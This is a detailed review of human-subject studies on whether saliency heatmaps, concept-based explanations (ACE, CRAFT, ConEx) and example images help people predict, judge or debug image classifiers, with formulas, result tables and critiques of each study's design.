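Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that someone who understands a classifier can predict its answers on new images, including its mistakes. To test whether heatmaps help, they showed participants images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then asked them to guess its answers on new images without heatmaps. If the test had included heatmaps, a map that simply encoded the predicted class would have let people guess perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

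Write $c(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to image $x$. Let $\psi_K(x)$ be the guess of a person who has studied $K$ images with heatmaps, and $\psi^0_K(x)$ the guess of a person who has studied the same images without them. Usefulness after $K$ images is then

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi_K(x) = c(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^0_K(x) = c(x)\big)}$$

A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. Participants studied five images and took a test on seven new ones, and did this three times, so $K$ was 5, 10 and 15. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of the three scores, which is close to their average. The score does not depend on the image's true label.

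Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person was assigned to one group for one task. For each task, six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and a seventh saw none. An eighth saw a control heatmap, computed without the classifier, that marked whatever stands out visually in the image. If heatmaps helped only by making people look harder, the control would help too.

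The three tasks posed different problems:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers had trained the network on biased photographs, so it went by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants had to discover this.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves have no telltale difference in outline. Participants had to find out which finer features it used, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
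- **Kit fox or red fox.** A standard ResNet50 often confuses these two ImageNet classes. Participants had to learn when it would do so.

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so a participant who always named the right animal would predict the network's answer only 50% of the time.

The table gives the Utility scores. Bold marks a method that did significantly better than no heatmap.

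| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient ("Saliency") | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy without a heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |

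On the huskies, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's output correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had seen no heatmaps. The gains on the leaves look smaller partly because accuracy there started at 75%, which limits Utility to 1.33. No method improved predictions on the foxes, even though the limit there was higher, at 1.67.

The fox experiment had about 30 people per group, each answering 21 questions, so it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. But five of the six methods scored below 1 and plain gradients scored 1.00, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger sample would confirm.

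The control heatmap did not help significantly in any task, which suggests that the gains on huskies and leaves came from information about the network. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak because the control scored slightly above 1 on the leaves.

Pixel-level maps did better on natural images than their speckled appearance would suggest. The plain gradient was among the worst methods on the huskies but tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that this depends on the size of the evidence. A gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into scattered dots, which a viewer can hardly recognise as background. Leaf veins and edges are fine structures, which the coarse cells of Grad-CAM and the large squares of occlusion blur. This explanation is plausible but not established, because plain gradients scored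 only slightly higher than Grad-CAM on the leaves (1.13 versus 1.10).

### Why the heatmaps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons.

To check whether the heatmaps were unfaithful, they calculated a deletion score for every method in every task. By this measure, the fox maps were no less faithful than the maps in the tasks where heatmaps helped. Across methods, faithfulness was only weakly related to usefulness, perhaps negatively, and some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves were among the most faithful. Insertion and a correlation test similar to Sensitivity-n predicted usefulness no better. These results show that nobody could have predicted from the usual scores that the fox maps would fail, but they don't prove that the maps were faithful, because deletion scores depend on the baseline value, as Picard and colleagues showed.

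The heatmaps might also have been too complex for people to understand. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by the size of each map after JPEG compression, since speckled images compress less than smooth ones. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the huskies, but there was no clear pattern on the leaves, and the fox maps were about as complex as those in the other tasks. Complexity may therefore explain why one method beats another in some tasks, but not why all six failed on the foxes.

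Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map marks snow in one photograph and grass in the next, a person can easily see the difference. If it marks the ears of both foxes, the person must still work out whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour.

To test this, they cut out the highest-scored patches for each class and compared them using LPIPS, a measure based on neural networks that approximates how different two images look to people. They report similarity as 1 minus LPIPS:

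| | Similarity of the highlighted patches, across the six methods |
|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.24 to 0.31 |
| Leaves | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.38 to 0.41 |

Across all methods and tasks, the more alike the patches looked, the less the heatmaps helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. Any such limit is not sharp, because in their own data Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves with a similarity of 0.411, which is higher than that of any method on the foxes.

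The similarity score depends on how alike the classes are, but also on how well the heatmap found the difference between them, because the patches come from the heatmap. On the huskies, a map that reliably marks the background yields patches of snow for one class and grass for the other, which look very different. A map that scatters its scores yields some patches of fur for both. Grad-CAM had the lowest similarity on the huskies, 0.241, and the highest Utility, possibly because it located the background best. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the quality of the maps rather than the similarity of the classes.

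### Judging whether a label is right

People who use a classifier often just need to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to make this decision. Each participant saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. Participants also saw a short definition of the labelled class and three random training images from it, in case they did not know the class.

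One group saw only this information. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the regions that best preserve the class score. Another group saw a control heatmap from an object detector, which marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. Instead of a heatmap, the last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

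Nguyen and colleagues also planned to test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped all three after a small pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to participants. The main results therefore cover only methods that produce smooth, coarse maps. For ImageNet as a whole, this pilot is the most direct sign that pixel-level maps are too hard to read for their usefulness to be measured. The leaf results show that this need not hold for every set of natural images.

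The researchers ran the study once with photographs from all of ImageNet and once with its 120 dog breeds:

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector (control heatmap) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

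On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, although one of them contained no information about the classifier. The nearest training images did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the object detector. In the small expert study, the six researchers who used nearest images also scored higher, averaging 76.7%, while the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%.

On the dogs, Extremal Perturbation and the nearest images made people significantly less accurate than confidence scores alone. Grad-CAM lowered accuracy by about one point, which was not significant. The researchers had added adversarial perturbations to a third of the photographs, and on these, showing an explanation along with the confidence score tended to make people agree with the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the heatmaps often covered a broad part of the dog's body without highlighting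 any feature that would identify the breed. Colin and colleagues suspected the same problem with the foxes.

These accuracies depend on an unusual mix of images. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of them, including the adversarial ones, so a person who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, which no group reached on the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs, weighted by how often the network gets such images right or wrong in practice. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule reached 80.8%, and people shown only the network's confidence score reached 84.8%. People shown heatmaps scored about 6 to 8 points higher than the rule, with a best result of 88.8%.

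This benefit looks real and is the best result for heatmaps in the study, but people who saw the object detector's map gained about as much. Marking the main object was apparently enough to produce the gain, perhaps because it helped people compare the object with the definition and the sample images. The gain therefore doesn't show that people learned anything about how the network reached its answer.

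The change in the share of correct labels can also reverse a comparison, even if people behave the same way. Suppose Anna accepts 95% of correct labels and rejects 50% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 85% and rejects 65%. When two-thirds of the labels are wrong, Anna scores 65% and Ben 72%. When 73% of the labels are right, as with this network on ImageNet, Anna scores 83% and Ben 80%. People with explanations did tend to accept more labels, which raises their scores when most labels are correct. That tendency can't explain the object detector's result, however, because its users rejected more labels than others did.

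On unaltered dog images, people shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the network alone, which reached 81.1%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how well people know the classes. About half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of which people know well, but few lay people can identify 120 dog breeds. Only the group shown the nearest training images beat the network, reaching 82.9%. The harm from those training images in the table above therefore came from the adversarial dog images, which the table includes.

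A larger experiment from 2025 also found that people struggle to judge labels with heatmaps. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people 16 images each with LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME maps and asked whether the classifier was right. They were correct 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but rated their confidence at 73% on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three colour schemes tested. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the maps helped, harmed or did nothing.

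### Finding a faulty classifier

Developers use heatmaps mostly to look for faults, and the husky result suggests that heatmaps work best for this. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs from four breeds at a time, along with the predicted labels and heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

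One classifier was sound. The others had faults that the researchers had introduced, such as a reliance on backgrounds or wrong labels in the training data. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five conditions:

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

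The testers rejected the classifier with wrong training labels most firmly, but they said this was because of its predictions, not the heatmaps. Most noticed that the heatmaps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings of it varied widely and some still recommended it.

The paper's summary states that people failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps, but the ratings support a milder conclusion. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower for the classifier that relied on backgrounds than for the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, it was no lower. The maps gave testers a reason for doubt, but many were unsure how much weight to give it.

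In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The network could classify the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the heatmaps marked the background. But heatmaps for mislabelled training images looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, so people could not have used them to find the wrong labels.

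*How explainable AI affects human performance* found a similar pattern across its 68 studies. Of the 47 that included a group without heatmaps, 55% reported at least one benefit, 70% at least one result with no effect, and 30% at least one harm. The figures overlap because one study can report all three. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault or bias in the model. They rarely helped when people had to classify the image themselves, whether the task was easy or hard.

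The review also describes how heatmaps mislead people looking for faults. Experienced developers sometimes stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. Viewers tended to assume that the areas a map marked were relevant if the label was right and irrelevant if the label was wrong.

### Automatic scores and human benefit

If an automatic score predicted how useful a heatmap is to people, developers could skip most of these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that compare a heatmap with a box people drew around the object. Across 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, the scores correlated weakly at best with people's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog photographs and for Extremal Perturbation on either dataset. People often answered correctly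 even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

These scores measure agreement with an outline, not faithfulness, so the result is weak evidence about deletion or insertion. The case against the faithfulness scores rests mainly on Colin and colleagues' comparison of six methods in three tasks, which gives few data points. One advantage of those data over Nguyen and colleagues' is that the choice of heatmap made a large difference to people on the huskies, from 1.06 for gradient × input to 1.34 for Grad-CAM. A good automatic score should have reflected that difference, and the faithfulness scores did not.

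In many other experiments, the quality of the heatmap could hardly have mattered. The systematic review describes a study in which people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and deliberately distorted heatmaps. Knowing where to look doesn't help much if the hard part is judging age from wrinkles. A weak correlation between a score and human performance may therefore mean that the score is bad or that the task didn't need a heatmap.

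One way to separate these possibilities is to control how correct the explanations are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict the output of a simulated time-series classifier from heatmaps that overlap with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Only the level of overlap differs between groups. Colin and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of faithfulness because their six methods also differ in coarseness and noise. Repeating the time-series design with photographs could isolate it.

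Human experiments are slower than a deletion test, but they aren't always expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) says they do so because human studies are hard to scale, but warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. If a language model predicts the classifier's answer from the input alone, a useless explanation would look informative.

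### Similar classes or natural images?

Neither Colin and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested digits, so the fox and dog results don't show that heatmaps work on digits and fail on photographs. Heatmaps helped with the huskies and leaves, which are also natural images, so the use of photographs can't be the only reason for the fox result.

Similar classes are a better candidate, but "similar" needs a careful definition. The researchers chose the two plant families in the leaf task because they look alike to a lay person. Heatmaps still helped, because the families differ in details that a person can see once someone points them out. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reaches much the same conclusion from the wider literature, that heatmaps are useful when the deciding feature has a definite place, is hard to find unaided and looks clearly different between the classes.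 On this account, the maps fail on the foxes because finding the right place does not reveal the difference.

The fox task covers only one pair of classes. It also differs from the leaf task in that people had to learn when a strategy goes wrong rather than learn a strategy that works. The network's mistakes on the foxes may follow no rule that people could learn from 15 examples. Half of the husky answers were mistakes too, but they had a single visible cause, the background.

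The review also describes two experiments by Shen and Huang (2020), in which people had to guess which wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. Heatmaps made their guesses worse when the mistake came from a similar appearance or a misleading background. They made no difference when the classifier had identified another object in the picture or when the original label was wrong. The result for similar appearance fits the idea that similar classes cause trouble. The result for misleading backgrounds fits less well with the husky result, where heatmaps helped people find a misleading background. One difference is that Colin and colleagues' participants could compare many examples of the same fault.

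Unlike heatmaps, the concept-level method CRAFT shows which features the network detected. It did not help people with the foxes either, which suggests that missing information about features is not the only obstacle to understanding the classifier.

Familiarity is another rival explanation, since nearly everyone knows the ten digits but few people know kit foxes or dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether they knew each class and estimated that this knowledge accounted for about 1 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. Familiarity can't fully explain the pattern in Colin and colleagues' results, because the leaf families were probably the least familiar classes.

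The review also includes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which heatmaps did not make people more accurate at classifying digits. The heatmaps also led people to agree with the classifier more often when it was unsure and less often when it was confident. So a heatmap of a digit, like one of a photograph, can be easy to read without improving people's decisions.

A 2018 study by Mac Aodha and colleagues, which the review also covers, comes closest to comparing both kinds of image. They taught people to distinguish Chinese characters, butterflies and eye diseases, and found that using heatmaps as feedback during training improved later accuracy. As in the leaf task, the learners had to find small distinguishing features in unfamiliar classes. This result suggests that heatmaps can be useful for both written characters and natural images if the task suits them.

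In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students plain gradient maps for 20 small images, 10 from Fashion-MNIST and 10 from CIFAR-10, and asked whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Maps from ordinary networks averaged 2.1 out of 5. Maps from adversarially trained networks averaged 3.0, and adding a smoothing step inside the network raised this to 3.3. The averages combine both datasets, so they don't show whether the grey clothing pictures were easier to read than the colour photographs.

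The better ratings also came with a drop in accuracy of about 10 percentage points on each dataset. Ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. In the study of MorphoSHAP, people strongly preferred its maps but did not recognise more objects with them.

Two experiments that used the nearest training images as explanations offer parts of a better design. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) showed 349 people a digit classifier's answers, each with three similar training images, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with photographs. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, so the researchers had to collect mistakes from several training runs. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) used the same kind of explanation for MNIST digits and for matched numerals in Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. This varied how familiar the participants were with the numerals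 while keeping the images equally simple.

A direct test of heatmaps would combine these ideas with Colin and colleagues' procedure. People would learn to predict a classifier on four pairs of classes: two similar digits, such as 4 and 9, two different digits, such as 0 and 1, two similar animals, such as the foxes, and two very different animals. For every pair, the researchers would use the same heatmap method, show the same share of classifier mistakes and include a group that sees no heatmaps. Heatmaps should fail on both pairs of animals if photographs are the problem, but fail on the foxes and help with the very different animals if similar classes are the problem. The 4 and 9 would be the most informative pair because they look alike overall but differ in one obvious stroke, much like the leaves once a person knows where to look.

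Even if class similarity turns out to be the cause, a good result on MNIST would not reliably predict results on ImageNet, because so many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart. A developer has to test heatmaps on such classes to find out whether they will help users with ImageNet.

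## Do concepts and examples supply what heatmaps leave out?

Concept-based explanations can show what a network responded to as well as where, but they did not help people with the ImageNet foxes on which heatmaps had failed. A heatmap that marks a fox's ear does not show whether the ear's shape, colour or texture mattered. On an MNIST digit, knowing the location is nearly enough, because a pen stroke has no colour or texture and little besides its shape and position can matter.

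Heatmaps are even more ambiguous for crowded scenes. In *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise photographs of political protests. For one photograph, the Grad-CAM map covered a group of people, but it was unclear whether the network had responded to the people, their clothes or their flags.

Concept-level explanations identify visual features that recur across many images and estimate how much each affects the class score. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe an ImageNet network that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Their method, also called CRAFT, traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in photographs of people with shovels.

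### How ACE and CRAFT find concepts

An earlier method, TCAV, measures the effect of a concept that the user has chosen in advance, and needs example images of it. ACE finds the concepts automatically:

1. It divides photographs of one class into segments of several sizes. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool that includes ACE, uses 50 photographs by default and divides each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which makes 7,250 segments.
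2. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a baseline value and records the activations in one layer.
3. It clusters segments with similar activations, into ten groups in *ConceptExplainer*. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
4. It discards outliers. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which introduced ACE, uses police vans as an example. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph and forms a cluster, while grass from a single photograph drops out.
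5. It ranks the remaining concepts by their TCAV scores.

Write $g$ for the network up to the chosen layer and $h$ for the rest, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. If $v_c$ is the direction in the layer's activations that represents concept $c$, the TCAV score is the share of the class's $N$ images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score:

$$\text{TCAV}_c = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{i : \nabla h(g(x_i)) \cdot v_c > 0\big\}$$

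This measures how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. If the class score is $10a + 0.001b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two concepts, both concepts get the top score of 1.

Fel and colleagues list other weaknesses of ACE. Each segment can belong to only one concept, the filled-in surroundings can distort the activations, and the user has to choose the layer. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which need no filling. It takes them from all the images that the network assigned to the class, including its mistakes. The crops' activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop, and CRAFT approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

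$$A \approx UW^\top, \qquad \min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \|A - UW^\top\|_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, stored as a pattern of activations. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Suppose two concepts have the patterns $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$. A crop with activations $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$ contains 1 unit of the first pattern and 0.5 of the second. ACE would assign this crop to only one cluster.

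To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts by random numbers $M_1, \dots, M_r$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of the variation in $Y$ that involves it, alone or in combination with others:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

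Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If $Y = M_1M_2$, so that the output is zero if either concept is absent, each index is about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

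CRAFT also makes a heatmap for each concept. It calculates how the amount of the concept in $U$ depends on the pixels, then applies an ordinary attribution method such as Grad-CAM to that amount instead of the class score. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Late layers can merge several features into one confusing concept. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeating the factorisation on them in an earlier layer.

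### What people learned from the concepts

Fel and colleagues tested ACE and CRAFT with the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. A Utility score of 1 again means that the explanation made no difference:

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
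| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People who had studied the full CRAFT explanations predicted about 94% of the network's answers on the huskies, compared with 82% for people who had studied Grad-CAM and 62% for people given no explanation. Much of this gain depended on the concept heatmaps, so location still mattered once people knew the concepts. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only 0.02, too small to show that concepts add much.

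On the foxes, accuracy averaged 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE, compared with 60% without an explanation. Concepts therefore helped most where heatmaps had already helped, and did not improve accuracy on the one ImageNet task. This may be because both kinds of fox produce similar concepts, such as ears and fur, which do not help a person predict when the network will confuse the two kinds.

The heatmap scores are identical to those from the earlier experiment, so Fel and colleagues probably recruited the concept groups separately. If so, differences between the participants could explain part of a small gap, such as the one on the leaves, but hardly the large one on the huskies.

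A concept can also fail because its examples have nothing obvious in common. Fel and colleagues checked this with an intruder test, which showed people five crops from one class and asked them to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | 36 machine-learning experts | 37 lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Sub-concepts from an earlier layer | 74.8% | 67.0% |

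Most concepts, though far from all, were therefore coherent enough for people to find the intruder. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts helped lay people significantly ($p = 0.043$) but not experts ($p = 0.18$). In a separate test, both groups saw crops that belonged to a concept and to one of its sub-concepts, and about 75% of the time they judged that the crop fitted the sub-concept better.

### Giving concepts names

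ACE and CRAFT show groups of image fragments, and the viewer has to decide what the fragments in each group have in common. ConEx, which Elisha and colleagues published in 2026, starts with words instead. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model looks for them in the photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and overlaps enough with the object. These two criteria left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

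ConEx represents a concept by the difference between two average activations, one over 100 segments that show the concept and one over 100 that show other concepts:

$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$$

If the averages are $(4, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$, the difference is $(3, 0)$, which removes the activity that all the segments share. ConEx then marks where this pattern occurs in a photograph and multiplies the result by an LRP map, so a region scores highly only if it contains the concept and contributed to the class score.

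Elisha and colleagues tested whether 58 people could recognise the concepts. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph with one concept highlighted and looked for the best match among five concepts from the same class. They could pick up to three concepts, or none. MCD is another automatic method for finding concepts.

| | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% |
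| ACE | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 34% | 62% |

The test covered five classes and did not include CRAFT. It also measured only readability, not whether people could predict the network's answers.

The choice of vocabulary also limits what ConEx can find. The vocabulary consists of attributes of the class, and ConEx favors those that lie on the object, so it would probably leave out the snow behind a husky. Snow was the correct explanation for the biased husky classifier, though Elisha and colleagues see excluding misleading background features as an advantage. ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores of the nine methods they compared on ImageNet, but those tests used standard networks, not ones with a known background bias.

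Any fixed list of concepts can cause similar trouble. *CE-FAM* (2025) warns that irrelevant concepts may rank highest. The example images for a concept can also be mislabelled. *Hide and Seek* (2026) examined concepts that a neural network seemed unable to recognise in a version of Broden, a collection of images with labelled concepts. It found that the labels were at fault and dropped 27 of the 170 concepts.

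*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to name the features that filters in a VGG-16 network respond to. GPT-4o described one filter as detecting "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". In a photograph of a cheeseburger, this filter responded to the French fries, and GPT-4o linked them to the prediction by noting that fries often come with cheeseburgers. This explanation may be right, but a language model could explain a feature just as fluently if it had little to do with the decision.

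Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate such explanations for eight ImageNet photographs. The volunteers agreed in 78% of ratings that the description matched the pattern in the filter's example images, but in only 61% that it matched the highlighted part of the photograph being explained. The second figure was 85% for the most important concept in each photograph and between 52% and 58% for the next four. A description that fits a filter's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for the photograph being explained.

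### Does the classifier use the concept?

A coherent, well-named concept may still have no effect on the network's answer. A clustering algorithm can find a group of leaves if a middle layer detects vegetation, even if later layers ignore it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires that researchers can test an explanation with controlled experiments and use it to change the model's behaviour.

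CRAFT's Sobol indices partly meet this requirement because they measure how the output changes when the amount of a concept changes. A concept the classifier doesn't use gets an index near zero. But the calculation uses the rebuilt activations $UW^\top$, not the original $A$. If the factorisation misses a pattern that the classifier relies on, that pattern gets no score. Readers therefore need to know how closely the rebuilt activations reproduce the original output, just as they need to know how well LIME's linear model fits.

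Fel shows that concept methods first build a dictionary of features and then implicitly apply an attribution method to its entries. Concept methods therefore still have the problems of attribution, such as having to choose what it means for a concept to be absent.

### Example images for single units

The nearest training images that helped people judge ImageNet labels explain one photograph at a time. Another approach explains one unit of a network, such as a filter, by showing the images that activate it most. If larger networks had units with clearer meanings, such explanations would become easier as models improve.

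Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether example images help people predict what activates a unit. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

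With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did at least as well with GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters, as with ConvNeXt-B, which is almost a decade newer and has 89 million. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference either. Synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than real photographs in every network the researchers tested with both.

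The 80% accuracy came from the easiest version of the task, which used the new photographs with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when people were shown real examples and came close to chance when they were shown synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but not how it responds to most others.

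Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, partly because they could rule out the wrong photograph using the examples that barely activated the unit. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the transformer beat its new baseline by about 26 points and the ResNet-50 by about 23.

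Their own study also drops single units, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Participants saw example images and heatmaps for a feature. They then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers, five of which have the same "base" size:

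| Network | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on large image collections without class labels. Their features were harder to interpret than those of the other networks. Accuracy on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a network was, although six networks is a small sample. Features that appeared in one compact area were easier to understand than those that spread across the image.

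People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement. A feature can therefore seem clear to people who have misunderstood it. The study also used a heatmap method, RISE, to determine the correct location, but the networks ranked in broadly the same order when the researchers used a different method.

### Matching the explanation to the question

Heatmaps are ambiguous partly because they can answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why dog?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Suppose a dog's snout adds 5 to both the "husky" and "shih-tzu" scores, while its pale eyes add 2 to "husky" only. The snout is the main answer to "Why husky?", but the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the eyes.

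They propose four faithfulness scores for different kinds of question. For "Why B and not A?", they black out the highest-scored pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and measure the area under the curve of

$$P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha),$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image without its top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels. A good map makes A overtake B quickly. For "Why dog?", they measure how far the probabilities of all the dog classes fall on average.

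With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the average score was 42.6 for questions about a group, such as "Why dog?", 22.6 for comparisons of two similar classes, and 4.5 for questions like "Why husky and not other dogs?". The researchers conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it because they come from different formulas.

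The main results contain no human study. In the fox task, people needed to know why the network chose one fox over the other, but standard heatmaps explain one class at a time. A map of the difference between the two classes might work better, though it would still show only a location.

### Classifying by named objects

Researchers can build a classifier whose inputs already have names, instead of explaining a finished network. Scholz and colleagues did this with 141,538 social media images from ten countries. A segmentation network first finds objects from a list of 1,203 types and records how much of the image each type covers. In one image, people cover 28%, posters 3% and flags 2%. A set of decision trees then uses only these numbers to decide whether the image shows a protest.

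To find out which objects mattered, the researchers shuffled the values for one type of object across the images and measured the drop in F1, an accuracy score that is 1 for a perfect classifier. Shuffling the area covered by people lowered F1 by 0.19, compared with 0.03 for flags and 0.02 for signboards. The researchers also found differences between countries, such as the importance of candles in Lebanon.

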